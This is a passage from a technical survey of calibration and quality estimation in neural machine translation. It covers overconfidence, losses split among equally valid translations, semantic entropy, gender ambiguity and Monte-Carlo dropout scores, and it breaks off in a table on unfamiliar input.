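Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, examined six publicly available models, five of them recurrent networks and one a Transformer. At each position, they gave the model the reference translation up to that point and compared its prediction for the next token with the actual one. They used a version of expected calibration error that covers all candidate tokens, weighted by probability, not just the most probable one.

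All six models had calibration errors, ranging from 2.9 to 9.8 percentage points. The five recurrent models were overconfident. In the top confidence bin of the English-Vietnamese model, average confidence was 0.98 but accuracy was only 0.82. The end-of-sentence marker was much worse calibrated than other tokens. When one English-German model predicted it with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95, the prediction was right only 60% of the time.

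Kumar and Sarawagi suspected that attention contributed to miscalibration. After cross-attention averages its inputs, the output distribution does not depend directly on how widely the attention weights were spread. They compared the calibration error at positions with an attention entropy of at least 1.0 with the error at the remaining positions. In four of the five recurrent models, the error was higher where attention was more spread out, for example 13.0 against 9.0 points for English-Vietnamese. A German-English model was the exception, with 2.3 against 3.8 points, but it showed the same pattern as the others among predictions with a probability of 0.8 or more. They left out the Transformer because it was unclear how to measure attention entropy across its many heads.

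A year earlier, Ott et al. (2018) had concluded in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that translation models were well calibrated. Their main test used whole sentences. For each English sentence, they collected the 200 French translations found by a wide beam search and added up the model's probabilities for them. If the total is 40%, a human translator's version should be among the 200 about 40% of the time. The observed rates matched the totals closely.

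Both conclusions can be right, partly because the models were different. Ott and colleagues used a convolutional network, an older design that does not closely resemble either of the other two architectures. When Kumar and Sarawagi measured an English-French model from the same software toolkit, they too found it well calibrated.

The tests also miss different errors. When 200 probabilities are added up, their errors can cancel. Suppose a model gives two translations probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while translators would choose them 10% and 30% of the time. Each probability is off by 0.2, but the total is 0.4 either way. Ott and colleagues found signs of such errors. French translations of the same sentence by two different people had an average BLEU score of 44.5 against each other, whereas two random samples from the model scored 28.6. The model was spreading its probability over too many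 sentences, which made its estimates for individual ones too low.

Both tests measure how well the model predicts what a human translator wrote, not whether a translation is correct. If 40% of translators would write "a fish sleeps" and the model gives it a probability of 0.4, the model is perfectly calibrated in this sense, but the chance that the translation is right is far above 40%.

### From the reference's words to the model's own

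In use, a translation model continues its own output rather than a reference translation. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for one English-German Transformer under both conditions. The gap was 1.39 points when they gave the model the reference's earlier words and 15.83 points when it continued its own output.

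That comparison probably overstates the change. Wang and colleagues labelled the tokens of the model's own output as right or wrong by aligning them with one reference, so a valid synonym counted as an error. Beam search also favours outputs with high token probabilities, even when those probabilities are too high. Still, a model that looks calibrated on reference text evidently needs another test on its own translations.

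Training choices affect calibration considerably. Label smoothing trains the model to assign a probability of, say, 0.9 to the correct token instead of 1, with the rest shared among the other tokens. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) describes a Transformer trained this way as "automatically calibrated" and reports that adjusting its probabilities afterwards made calibration worse. Wang and colleagues scored the model's own output and found that smoothing reduced the calibration error from 20.75 to 14.26 points. A variant that smoothed confident predictions more strongly reduced it to 5.07. Enlarging both the encoder and the decoder improved translation but worsened calibration slightly, while deepening only the encoder improved translation and left calibration almost unchanged.

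They also found that nouns, verbs and adjectives were more prone to miscalibration than function words. This fits the Estonian example, though the kind of error varied. Predictions tended to be overconfident for verbs and, on the larger data sets, underconfident for adjectives.

### What changes the link between probability and quality

Further training can make a model's probabilities less informative about translation quality, even when the translations don't get worse. Fomicheva and colleagues trained an Estonian-English Transformer for 60 passes over its data and evaluated it after each one. They measured quality with Meteor, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference, rather than with human ratings. Translation quality levelled off, but the correlation between probability and quality kept falling. Once a model predicts most of its training tokens correctly, it can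 reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident in them, and that extra confidence carries over to its mistakes.

The decoding method matters too. For a separate comparison on 400 Estonian sentences, they did collect human ratings:

| System | Average rating | Correlation with log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, beam search | 58.9 | 0.482 |
| Transformer, sampling | 42.0 | 0.533 |
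| Transformer, diverse beam search | 55.1 | 0.424 |
| Recurrent network, beam search | 43.6 | 0.502 |

Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability. Its translations were much worse than those from beam search, but their probabilities tracked quality slightly better. Diverse beam search, which pushes the candidates to differ from one another, produced worse translations, and its probabilities tracked quality less well.

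Ott and colleagues had already found a reason why sampling might help. They replaced certain words in the training data with one of two substitutes at a fixed rate, then checked how often the trained model used each. Sampling reproduced the rate closely, while beam search overused the more common substitute. The probabilities of sampled text are therefore closer to real frequencies. But a correlation can also rise merely because the translations vary more in quality, and with 400 sentences a difference of 0.05 in correlation could easily be due to chance. A drop of 17 rating points is also too large to accept for a slightly better warning signal.

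Noise in the training data can cause a more serious failure. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1 to 2.0% of their training pairs, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source sentence. Their English-French model gave the first copied word a very low probability, but after about three copied words it continued copying with near certainty. An output left entirely in English could therefore rank near the top of the candidates by log-probability and near the bottom by BLEU. Wider beams were more likely to keep the improbable first word and reach such a copy. Discarding any output that shares half or more of its words with the source is a simple remedy for this particular error.

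### Where the question stands

Recent calibration work on encoder-decoder models has dealt largely with speech recognition. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added noise to 400 recorded sentences and transcribed them with a medium-sized English version of Whisper. When the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise, the calibration error was 0.041. When the noise was 5 to 18 decibels louder than the speech, the error was 0.086, and 11.1% of all tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. As noise increased, accuracy began to fall sharply before calibration did, so at some noise levels Whisper made many more mistakes but its probabilities still reflected them.

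Whisper's token probabilities were well calibrated, but they did not reliably separate wrong tokens from right ones. Even in the mildest noise, a confidence threshold that accepted a quarter of the wrong tokens also rejected about a quarter of the right ones. Huo and colleagues trained a small network to find overconfident tokens and lower their confidence, which reduced the calibration error in heavy noise from 0.086 to 0.036. The share of tokens misjudged at a similar threshold in the same noise fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

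For translation, the newer evidence comes mainly from decoder-only models. Marashian and colleagues compared token probabilities with errors that people had marked in the 2024 translation competition. The calibration error was 0.15 for Aya 23 and 0.10 for Llama 3 70B. Llama's probabilities, where they were off, were too low, whereas older studies had mostly found that models' probabilities were too high. The older studies used different models, but they also defined errors differently. A human annotator leaves a good synonym unmarked, while a comparison with a single reference counts it as wrong. This lowers the measured accuracy and makes the same probabilities look overconfident.

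It is still an open question whether today's encoder-decoder translators are calibrated against human judgement, and there is no agreed way to measure this for whole translations. Flores and colleagues note that calibration error assumes an output is either right or wrong, and that text generation lacks an equivalent for degrees of quality. Kumar and Sarawagi tried such a measure in 2019. They scored each translation with BLEU against 100 samples from the same model, took the average as the model's predicted quality, and compared it with the translation's BLEU score against the real reference. This gave sensible results for the recurrent models but failed for the Transformer, whose samples were almost identical.

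Another option is to train the model so that its probabilities track translation quality. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) took about 2,000 English sentences, generated 16 translations of each into every target language, and scored them with a large version of the COMETKiwi metric. They then trained decoder-only translation models to maximise the Pearson correlation between these scores and the log-probabilities. The log-probability of the resulting 13-billion-parameter model tracked expert ratings of English-German translations better than a standard COMETKiwi model did, and the translations also improved. The method needs no new human ratings, although the metric was itself trained on earlier ones. Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters without this training improved the translations but barely changed how well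 probability tracked their quality.

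## Outputs with several correct versions

Both "I will begin" and "I will start" are correct translations of the German sentence *Ich werde anfangen*. A softmax layer cannot give both "begin" and "start" a probability near one, because its probabilities must sum to one. If the two words are equally likely, each gets at most 0.5. Dinh and Niehues showed in 2025 that k equally good tokens can have a probability of at most 1/k each, however well the model has learned the language.

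### How the losses add up

A faultless translation can have a low probability because other versions are equally good. In a 20-token translation, for example, there may be five positions where two words would do equally well and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model gives the words at the other 15 positions a probability of 1, the sentence has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 0.031, and is one of 32 equally good versions. With ten such positions there are 1,024 versions, each with a probability below 0.001.

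Suppose another 20-token translation has one mistranslated noun, and the model gave that noun a probability of 0.1 and every other token a probability of 1. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.1, about three times that of the faultless sentence with five choices. Dividing the log-probability by length doesn't help, since the average per token is −0.12 for the bad translation and −0.17 for the good one.

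Real cases can be more extreme. Dinh and Niehues examined the probabilities that Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, gave to "Function: Switch to the next program step (display)", a translation from German. Human raters scored the translation 0.97 out of 1. Tower gave "Switch" a probability of only 0.05, lower than "Proceed", "Continue", "Move", "Go" and "Advance", none of which got more than 0.12. Its probability for the whole sentence rounds to 0.00.

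To check that the task causes the spreading, Dinh and Niehues ran the speech model Whisper Large V3 both as a transcriber and as a translator. Most of its tokens had a probability close to 1 when it transcribed, but the probabilities were much more spread out when it translated. In translating a Vietnamese sentence about watching wildlife, the model wrote "Some animals" and then divided its probability between a comma, "like" and "such as", all of which were fine. A few words later it again gave every candidate a low probability, but this time it wrote "raccoons" where the speaker had said giraffes, and the probabilities alone do not distinguish this error from the earlier choice between valid wordings.

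### What a single reference teaches

The softmax layer is only half of the cause. Suppose the training data contains *Ich werde anfangen* twice, once with each translation. Training minimises the sum of −ln p over the reference tokens, which for the last word of these two pairs is

−ln p(begin) − ln p(start)

Suppose one reference translation uses "begin" and another uses "start". If the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.99 and "start" 0.01, the total loss is 4.62. The loss is lowest, at 1.39, when each word gets 0.5. If 70% of translators wrote "begin", the lowest loss would come from giving it 0.7. The model therefore learns how often people write each word rather than whether the word is acceptable.

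Replacing the softmax with a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), doesn't solve this on its own. The sigmoid turns each token's score z into a separate probability between 0 and 1, so the probabilities no longer have to sum to one. But if training treats every token except the reference as wrong, "begin" is right in one pair and wrong in the other. If the model gives "begin" probability p in both pairs, its total loss for that token is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is again lowest at p = 0.5.

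Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, had already tried sigmoid outputs for translation. They pointed out that when two sentences have a probability of 0.5 each, these probabilities do not separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. To let the probabilities of two correct versions both rise, they gave the part of the loss that penalises non-reference tokens a weight α, usually below one. The loss for "begin" becomes −ln p − α ln(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at p = 1/(1 + α). With α = 0.2, "begin" and "start" can both reach 0.83. However, the weight also raises the probabilities of rare mistakes in the training data. By the same calculation, a wrong word that appears in 5% of the references would get a probability of 0.21.

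Stahlberg and Kumar wanted better translations rather than confidence scores, but one of their experiments shows how much splitting probability among correct versions can reduce translation quality. They used exact search instead of beam search to find the most probable output of each German-English model. The softmax model's BLEU score was 23.7, compared with 39.6 under beam search, largely because its most probable outputs were too short. A full-length translation shares its probability with all its paraphrases, while an empty output has no paraphrases. With sigmoid outputs and α = 0.2, exact search reached 39.1.

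### Reading the list of candidates

A model that knows several good translations should still rate them all above the bad ones. Flores and colleagues therefore looked beyond the best candidate to the whole list that beam search produces. With p₁ as the probability of the best beam and pₖ as that of the k-th best, their two scores are

Ratio = p₁ / pₖ

Tail thinness = Σᵢ pᵢ²

For tail thinness, they first rescale the probabilities of all the beams to sum to one. Three invented lists of five beams show how the scores behave:

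| Beam probabilities | Ratio, k = 5 | Ratio, k = 3 | Tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 46 | 46 | 0.85 |
| 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.02, 0.02 | 16 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.32, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.22 |

A model with three good translations and a model that weakly prefers one translation can both assign 0.32 to their best beam. The ratio separates the two models clearly when k is 5, but ranks them in the wrong order when k is 3, because the third beam is still one of the good translations. Flores and colleagues chose k for each task using validation data. Translation and summarisation generally needed a larger k than question answering.

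Tail thinness needs no such choice, but it removes only part of the penalty. If there are n equally probable beams and no others, tail thinness is exactly 1/n, which is also the highest probability that softmax can give each of n equally probable tokens.

The experiment used fine-tuned versions of BART and Flan-T5 on nine data sets, with 100 beams for every input. Flores and colleagues compared their scores with seven baselines, four of which run the model with dropout left on. The table gives Spearman correlations with automatic quality measures (BLEU for translation). The best baseline is chosen separately for each data set.

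| Data set | BART, best baseline | BART, tail thinness | Flan-T5, best baseline | Flan-T5, tail thinness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino-English | 0.516 | 0.649 | 0.508 | 0.380 |
| German-English | 0.512 | 0.648 | 0.462 | 0.190 |
| Russian-English | 0.602 | 0.779 | 0.488 | 0.506 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 0.242 | 0.255 | 0.367 | 0.451 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 0.394 | 0.493 | 0.577 | 0.582 |
| Debate summaries | 0.489 | 0.518 | 0.253 | 0.354 |
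| Reddit summaries | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.577 | 0.300 |
| CNN news summaries | 0.295 | 0.100 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| XSum news summaries | 0.323 | 0.131 | 0.383 | 0.212 |

With BART, the gains over the best baseline on translation were large, though that baseline was different for German than for Filipino and Russian. With Flan-T5, tail thinness was slightly ahead on Russian but far behind on German and Filipino. The ratio followed much the same pattern. On both sets of news summaries, dropout-based scores did best with both models. Flores and colleagues suggest that 100 beams were too few there, since a summary can have far more good versions than that. Using more beams would add to the score's already heavy computation.

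Some Flan-T5 translations from Filipino had high confidence but mistranslated a few key terms, which changed the meaning of the sentence. A longer list of candidates can't reveal such an error if the same wrong term appears in all the probable ones.

### Adding up the rivals

Dinh and Niehues make their correction at each token instead, which takes only one pass. Their 2025 method sorts the candidate tokens by probability and looks for sharp drops, where the next probability is lower by more than 30% and by more than 0.005. Tokens above the last sharp drop count as dominant. If the model wrote a dominant token, that token's score is the sum of all the dominant probabilities. Otherwise, the score is the token's own probability. The sentence's score is the average of its token scores.

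Suppose "begin" has a probability of 0.48, "start" 0.44 and "finish" 0.06, with the remaining 0.02 split among tokens below 0.001 each. The probabilities drop sharply before and after "finish", but not between "begin" and "start". All three words are therefore dominant, and the score for "begin" rises from 0.48 to their combined probability of 0.98. The score for "finish" also rises to 0.98, although it means the opposite. Beam search would rarely write "finish" here, but a translation from another system might contain it, and forced decoding would then give the error a nearly perfect score.

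Most of the dominant tokens seem valid. Two annotators reviewed 50 samples and accepted 89% of the dominant tokens in Vietnamese-English speech translation. They accepted 67% in English transcription, which usually has one right answer.

Across 19 combinations of model and test set, the average correlation with automatic quality labels was 0.083 for raw probability, 0.208 for entropy and 0.268 for the summed score. Entropy alone gave most of the gain over raw probability. With human ratings of English-German translations by other systems, the correlation rose from 0.070 to 0.173, while a supervised estimator reached 0.328. In a side test on three models, a sentence's lowest token score correlated better with its quality than its average token score did, with means of 0.37 and 0.31.

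The method makes confidence estimates worse for very weak models. The smallest version of Whisper translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", its dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", all plausible English but unrelated to the recording. Adding up their probabilities made the hallucination look more reliable. Dinh and Niehues recommend having a stronger model score the output in such cases.

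### A second output layer

In 2026, Dinh and Niehues trained a separate layer to score translation quality. It takes the same hidden state as the softmax layer and gives every token an independent sigmoid probability. The original model is unchanged and produces the translation. The quality score is the product of the new layer's probabilities for the tokens in the translation. The method requires no human ratings.

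At each training step, the layer learns to give the reference token a high score and ten other tokens low scores. Dinh and Niehues exclude dominant tokens from those ten. If the reference is "begin" and "start" is also dominant, they leave "start" out of that step, so the layer doesn't learn to give it a low score.

The choice of the ten tokens strongly affects how well the scores correlate with translation quality. The researchers tested several options on Transformer Base, a small encoder-decoder model they had trained themselves, using its own English-German translations from the 2022 competition. With random tokens, the correlation was 0.163, lower than plain softmax at 0.199. Most random tokens are so obviously wrong that the layer learned to give almost everything else a score near 1. Drawing common tokens more often raised the correlation to 0.521, and excluding the dominant ones raised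 it to 0.588. For DeltaLM, a larger encoder-decoder model, drawing common tokens more often gave only 0.209, and excluding the dominant ones raised that to 0.508.

With a slightly different final recipe, the results were as follows. COMETKiwi is the supervised estimator, and the competition translations come from other systems.

| Scoring model and translations | Source of quality labels | Softmax | Summed | Sigmoid layer | COMETKiwi |
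|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Base, own English-German, 2022 | XCOMET | 0.199 | 0.367 | 0.586 | 0.722 |
| Transformer Base, competition English-German, 2022 | People | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.166 | 0.365 |
| Tower, competition, four language pairs, 2024 | People | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
| Tower, biomedical, seven language pairs | People | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

The first row may overstate COMETKiwi's performance because the model is related to XCOMET, but COMETKiwi also leads clearly on the competition translations that people rated. It was trained on ratings of that kind of text.

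On biomedical text, however, the sigmoid layer beat COMETKiwi on all seven language pairs. The labels came from human ratings, so a shared bias between metrics can't explain the result. COMETKiwi probably did worse because it was trained on few ratings of medical translations, while the sigmoid layer does not depend on ratings. The summed score, which needs no training, did almost as well as the sigmoid layer, at 0.314. It is probably the first thing to try on unfamiliar text when no ratings are available.

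The new layer also takes up memory. It adds about 10% to the parameters of Transformer Base and 31% to those of DeltaLM, which has a large vocabulary, but only 2% to those of Tower.

### Entropy over meanings

Two good translations can differ in more than one word. "I will begin tomorrow" and "Tomorrow I'm going to start" share almost no tokens at the same positions, so a correction applied to single tokens can't account for their equivalence. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares whole outputs. As *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) explains, it groups sampled outputs that share a meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group before computing the entropy.

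Suppose ten samples for *Ich werde anfangen* contain "I will begin" four times, "I will start" three times, "I'll begin" twice and "I will catch" once, from confusing *anfangen* with *fangen*. The entropy over the four wordings is 1.28. The first three wordings mean the same thing, so there are two meanings, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy over meanings is 0.33.

This example weights each group by its number of samples, whereas the original version uses the model's probabilities for the group's members. The version with counts, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls cluster-assignment entropy, doesn't need access to those probabilities. Both are uncertainty scores. To judge a particular output, one would use its group's share of the samples, which is 0.9 for "I will begin" and 0.1 for "I will catch". If all ten samples had been "I will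 catch", the entropy would be zero.

Outputs are usually grouped with an entailment model, a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, but the grouping can be wrong. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that such models did not work well on translations with small but important differences, such as "fully enclosed space" and "all enclosed space". They used GPT-4.1 to label 200,000 pairs and trained a smaller model on those labels. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment model by grouping outputs according to the distance between their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

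### When the source really is ambiguous

Entropy over meanings should fall when outputs differ only in wording and rise when the source has more than one meaning. Translation from English is a good way to test the second condition, because many languages require a gender that English leaves open. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) uses sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair". The mechanic's gender is open here, so a good model should produce both masculine and feminine forms. The paper also uses versions in which "he" or "she" replaces "they" and makes the gender clear.

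They drew 128 translations of each sentence from two encoder-decoder translators, OPUS-MT and M2M100. Instead of sorting the translations into groups, their main measure takes the average similarity of each translation to all the others and uses its negative logarithm as the surprisal. The average of these surprisals is the entropy:

| Target language | OPUS-MT, gender clear | OPUS-MT, gender open | M2M100, gender clear | M2M100, gender open |
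|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| French | 1.79 | 1.43 | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.83 | 2.29 |

In Spanish and French, both models were less uncertain when the source left the gender open. The mechanic example shows why. With "they", OPUS-MT wrote only masculine forms in all four languages. With "she", the pronoun conflicted with the stereotype, and the Spanish model wrote the feminine in just 43 of 128 samples. Its entropy was therefore highest with "she", even though that pronoun settles the gender.

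The higher entropy that makes Ukrainian and Russian look better in the table does not necessarily mean that the translations varied in gender, because the measure responds to any difference between them. In the Ukrainian translations of the mechanic sentence with "they", entropy was 2.38 although every noun was masculine. The ranking of languages by entropy also doesn't match translation quality, since OPUS-MT translated into Spanish and French better than into Ukrainian or Russian.

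Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested a version of OPUS-MT that they had modified to weaken the link between professions and gender. In Spanish, it wrote 55 feminine forms for "she", up from 43. In Ukrainian, it wrote a feminine form in every sample, even for "they", so it was still certain of a gender without justification.

Mo and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in Chinese-English translation with the Qwen family of decoder-only language models. They drew 50 translations per sentence and grouped them by meaning. In every model, the average entropy was higher for ambiguous sentences than for similar unambiguous ones, but the difference was modest. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the average entropy was 1.61 for ambiguous sentences and 1.31 for unambiguous ones before instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to follow requests. After instruction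 tuning, the averages were 0.44 and 0.38, so most of the entropy and most of the difference had disappeared.

One test sentence, 保护主人的猫, can mean "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". Before instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 gave the first meaning in 46% of its samples and the second in 36%. After tuning, all 50 of its samples gave the second meaning, while all 50 samples from the tuned 14-billion-parameter model gave the first. Both tuned models had zero entropy on this sentence, and only comparing the two would have revealed the ambiguity.

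## Monte-Carlo dropout

Comparing two models can reveal uncertainty that neither shows on its own, but training a second model just for that takes a lot of computation. Monte-Carlo dropout instead creates many slightly different versions of one trained model. It runs the model repeatedly on the same input, switching off a random selection of units each time, and measures how much the outputs differ.

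### Dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference

Ordinary training ends with a single value for every weight in the network. Other values might have fitted the training data just as well, and on unfamiliar input they might produce quite different results. A Bayesian model keeps all of them in play. It gives each setting of the weights, ω, a probability in the light of the training data D, called the posterior, and averages the predictions over all the settings:

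p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(ω), and adjusts q to match the posterior as closely as q's form allows.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that dropout training already approximates the posterior over a network's weights with a particular distribution, q. Sampling from q takes a fixed weight matrix for each layer and sets random columns to zero, which has the same effect as switching off the units that feed those columns. Bringing q close to the posterior means minimising the sum of a term that measures how badly weights drawn from q fit the training data and a penalty on large weights. If the first term is estimated with a single random draw per training example, the sum becomes the usual dropout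 training loss, with weight decay as the penalty.

A network trained with dropout has therefore already fitted q. Each run with a new random set of units switched off amounts to drawing one set of weights from q, and averaging the outputs of many such runs approximates the integral. Strictly, the result applies to networks with dropout before every weight layer, which approximate a deep Gaussian process, a kind of probability distribution over functions.

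In one demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1 to twelve angles and showed each version to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network classified the image as a 5 at two of the angles. But over 100 runs with dropout on, the scores for different digits varied so widely that they overlapped, which gave a reason to pass the image to a person.

### Rescoring one output or generating new ones

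For translation, there are two ways to use the repeated runs. Rescoring keeps the translation fixed:

1. Translate the source sentence as usual, with dropout off, and keep the output.
2. Turn dropout on, normally at the rate used in training.
3. Run the model over the source and the finished output (forced decoding), and record the average log-probability per token.
4. Repeat step 3 with a new random selection of units each time, until there are N values, s₁ to s_N.
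5. Take their mean, their variance or a combination of the two.

Fomicheva and colleagues defined three scores of this kind:

D-TP = (1/N) Σₙ sₙ

D-Var = (1/N) Σₙ sₙ² − (D-TP)²

D-Combo = 1 − D-TP / D-Var

The three translations below have invented values for four dropout passes. With dropout off, the first two have the same log-probabilities as the Estonian translations that people rated 62 and 1.

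| Translation | Dropout off | Four passes with dropout | D-TP | D-Var | D-Combo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.50 | −0.55, −0.60, −0.60, −0.65 | −0.60 | 0.00125 | 481 |
| Bad, fragile | −0.48 | −0.70, −0.80, −1.00, −1.10 | −0.90 | 0.025 | 37 |
| Bad, stable | −1.90 | −1.95, −2.00, −2.00, −2.05 | −2.00 | 0.00125 | 1,601 |

With dropout off, the fragile translation scores slightly better than the good one. D-TP ranks the three translations sensibly, because the fragile translation loses much more probability when some units are dropped. D-Var also identifies the fragile translation, but does not distinguish the good translation from the stable bad one, which the model gives a low probability every time. Fomicheva and colleagues treat a high D-Combo value as a sign of a bad translation, which would make the fragile translation the best of the three.

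The other approach is to let each perturbed model write its own translation by beam search and then measure how alike the N translations are. D-Lex-Sim, also from Fomicheva and colleagues, is the average similarity over all pairs of translations, measured with Meteor, which gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases. (As printed, the formula counts each pair in both directions but divides by the number of pairs, so it comes to twice the average. That makes no difference to a correlation.)

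Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, whose title is Dutch for "What did you say?", measured disagreement instead. For a list of numbers, the variance is half the average squared distance between two random draws. They carried this over to sentences, with one minus the BLEU score as the distance:

BLEUVar = average over all pairs of (1 − BLEU(hᵢ, hⱼ))²

Suppose that three passes produce translations whose pairwise similarities are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. D-Lex-Sim is 0.9, and BLEUVar is (0 + 0.01 + 0.04)/3, or 0.017. If the similarities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, D-Lex-Sim falls to 0.2 and BLEUVar rises to 0.65. (In practice the two would use different similarity measures.)

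D-TP is a confidence score in the sense of Lin and colleagues, because it applies to one particular output. D-Lex-Sim and BLEUVar are uncertainty scores, because they would be the same for a given source sentence whichever translation a user was looking at.

The two methods also differ in computation. Rescoring needs N passes, but in a Transformer each pass can process all the tokens of the finished sentence at once. Generating new translations takes N separate beam searches, each of which produces its tokens one at a time. The translations must then be compared in pairs, which means 45 comparisons for ten translations and 435 for thirty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) chose rescoring partly for this reason in *Improving Back-Translation with Uncertainty-based Confidence Estimation*. The passes are independent, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel and take no longer than a single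 pass, but the total computation is the same.

### What the perturbed models write

With dropout on, the Estonian-English model of Fomicheva and colleagues produced these translations of the sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika and of the sentence about inner and outer views:

| Fish from Lake Tanganyika | A split between two views |
|---|---|
| There will be a silver thread and a penny from Tanzer. | Then, however, there may be a split between internal and external viewpoints. |
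| There is an attempt at a silver greed and a carpenter from Tanzeri. | Then, however, there may be a gap between internal and external viewpoints. |
| There will be a silver bullet and a candle from Tanzer. | Then there may be a split between internal and external viewpoints. |
| The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin. | Then there may be a split between internal and external viewpoints. |

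The translations on the right are all acceptable paraphrases of one another. Those on the left have little in common except references to silver. Two of them partly reflect the verb, since *püütakse* can mean either "is caught" or "is attempted", but none mentions a fish or a lake.

When a translation is poor, Monte-Carlo dropout can produce more varied alternatives than beam search. Fomicheva, Specia and Guzmán (2020), in *Multi-Hypothesis Machine Translation Evaluation*, give the example of an Estonian sentence that credits Kant with refining the concept of matter. The model's translation, which people rated 3 out of 100, left out Kant's name and mentioned "the merit of pardoning". The other beam candidates repeated the mistake and varied only in details such as "push" or "impetus". The translations generated with dropout differed more, and one introduced a "Mrs Kant".

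They also measured the difference on 400 Estonian sentences, using BLEU to compare each translation with a set of alternatives. The average similarity had a correlation of 0.02 with human ratings when the alternatives came from the same beam, 0.43 when they came from dropout, and 0.42 when they came from three online systems.

On a larger set of 1,000 Estonian sentences, comparing a translation with its dropout alternatives worked better than comparing it with a human reference. With BLEU, the correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for the dropout alternatives and 0.42 for the reference. With BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.65. For English-Czech news the human reference worked better, at 0.42 against 0.33 with BERTScore, although many of those sentences had only a few human ratings.

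### How well the dropout scores tracked human ratings

On the six language pairs of the 2020 data set, Fomicheva and colleagues used 30 passes and a dropout rate of 0.3, the same as in training. As before, they reversed the signs of scores for which a high value should indicate a bad translation. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings.

| Language pair | Log-probability, one pass | D-TP | D-Lex-Sim | D-Var | D-Combo | Predictor-Estimator | BERT-based estimator |
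|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian-English | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.332 | 0.383 | 0.685 | 0.763 |
| Estonian-English | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 0.356 | 0.475 | 0.477 | 0.635 |
| Nepali-English | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.600 | 0.299 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.546 |
| Sinhala-English | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.513 | 0.307 | 0.286 | 0.374 | 0.473 |
| English-Chinese | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.232 | 0.225 | 0.190 | 0.371 |
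| English-German | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.189 | 0.145 | 0.273 |

D-TP beat the single-pass log-probability on all six pairs. The increase for Estonian, from 0.486 to 0.642, is the one that stands out, but it isn't typical. On the other five pairs the gain was between 0.05 and 0.08. In the separate comparison on 400 Estonian sentences, D-TP raised the correlation only from 0.482 to 0.526, so about 0.05 is probably a better guide to what dropout adds. (An ensemble of separately trained models did about as well as D-TP there.)

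D-Lex-Sim did better than D-TP on Nepali and Sinhala, the pairs with the least training data, but worse on the other four. On English-German, it did worse than even the single-pass score. D-Lex-Sim also takes more compute, so D-TP seems the better default unless the translation model is weak.

Variance alone did worse than the ordinary log-probability on every pair. Fomicheva and colleagues say this is because variance leaves out the probability the model assigned to the output, as with the stable bad translation in the invented example.

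The last two columns show supervised estimators, trained on the rated training portion of the same data set. The Predictor-Estimator is a recurrent network that first learns to predict words from parallel text. The stronger estimator starts from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Fomicheva and colleagues judged the dropout scores to rival the BERT-based estimator on four of the six pairs. The best dropout score was ahead on Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala, and only 0.014 behind on German. The BERT-based estimator was clearly better on Romanian and Chinese. This was a strong result in 2020 for a score that uses no rated examples, but today a dropout score would have to match later estimators such as COMETKiwi.

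### Unfamiliar input

If the Bayesian argument is right, the perturbed models should agree on familiar input and disagree on unfamiliar input. Fomicheva and colleagues tested this with their Estonian-English model. The familiar sentences came from the held-out part of the model's training collection, and the unfamiliar ones were the 500 Wikipedia sentences furthest from the training data, as measured by the encoder's hidden states.

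| Average log-probability | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, dropout off | −0.440 | −0.445 | 0.005 |
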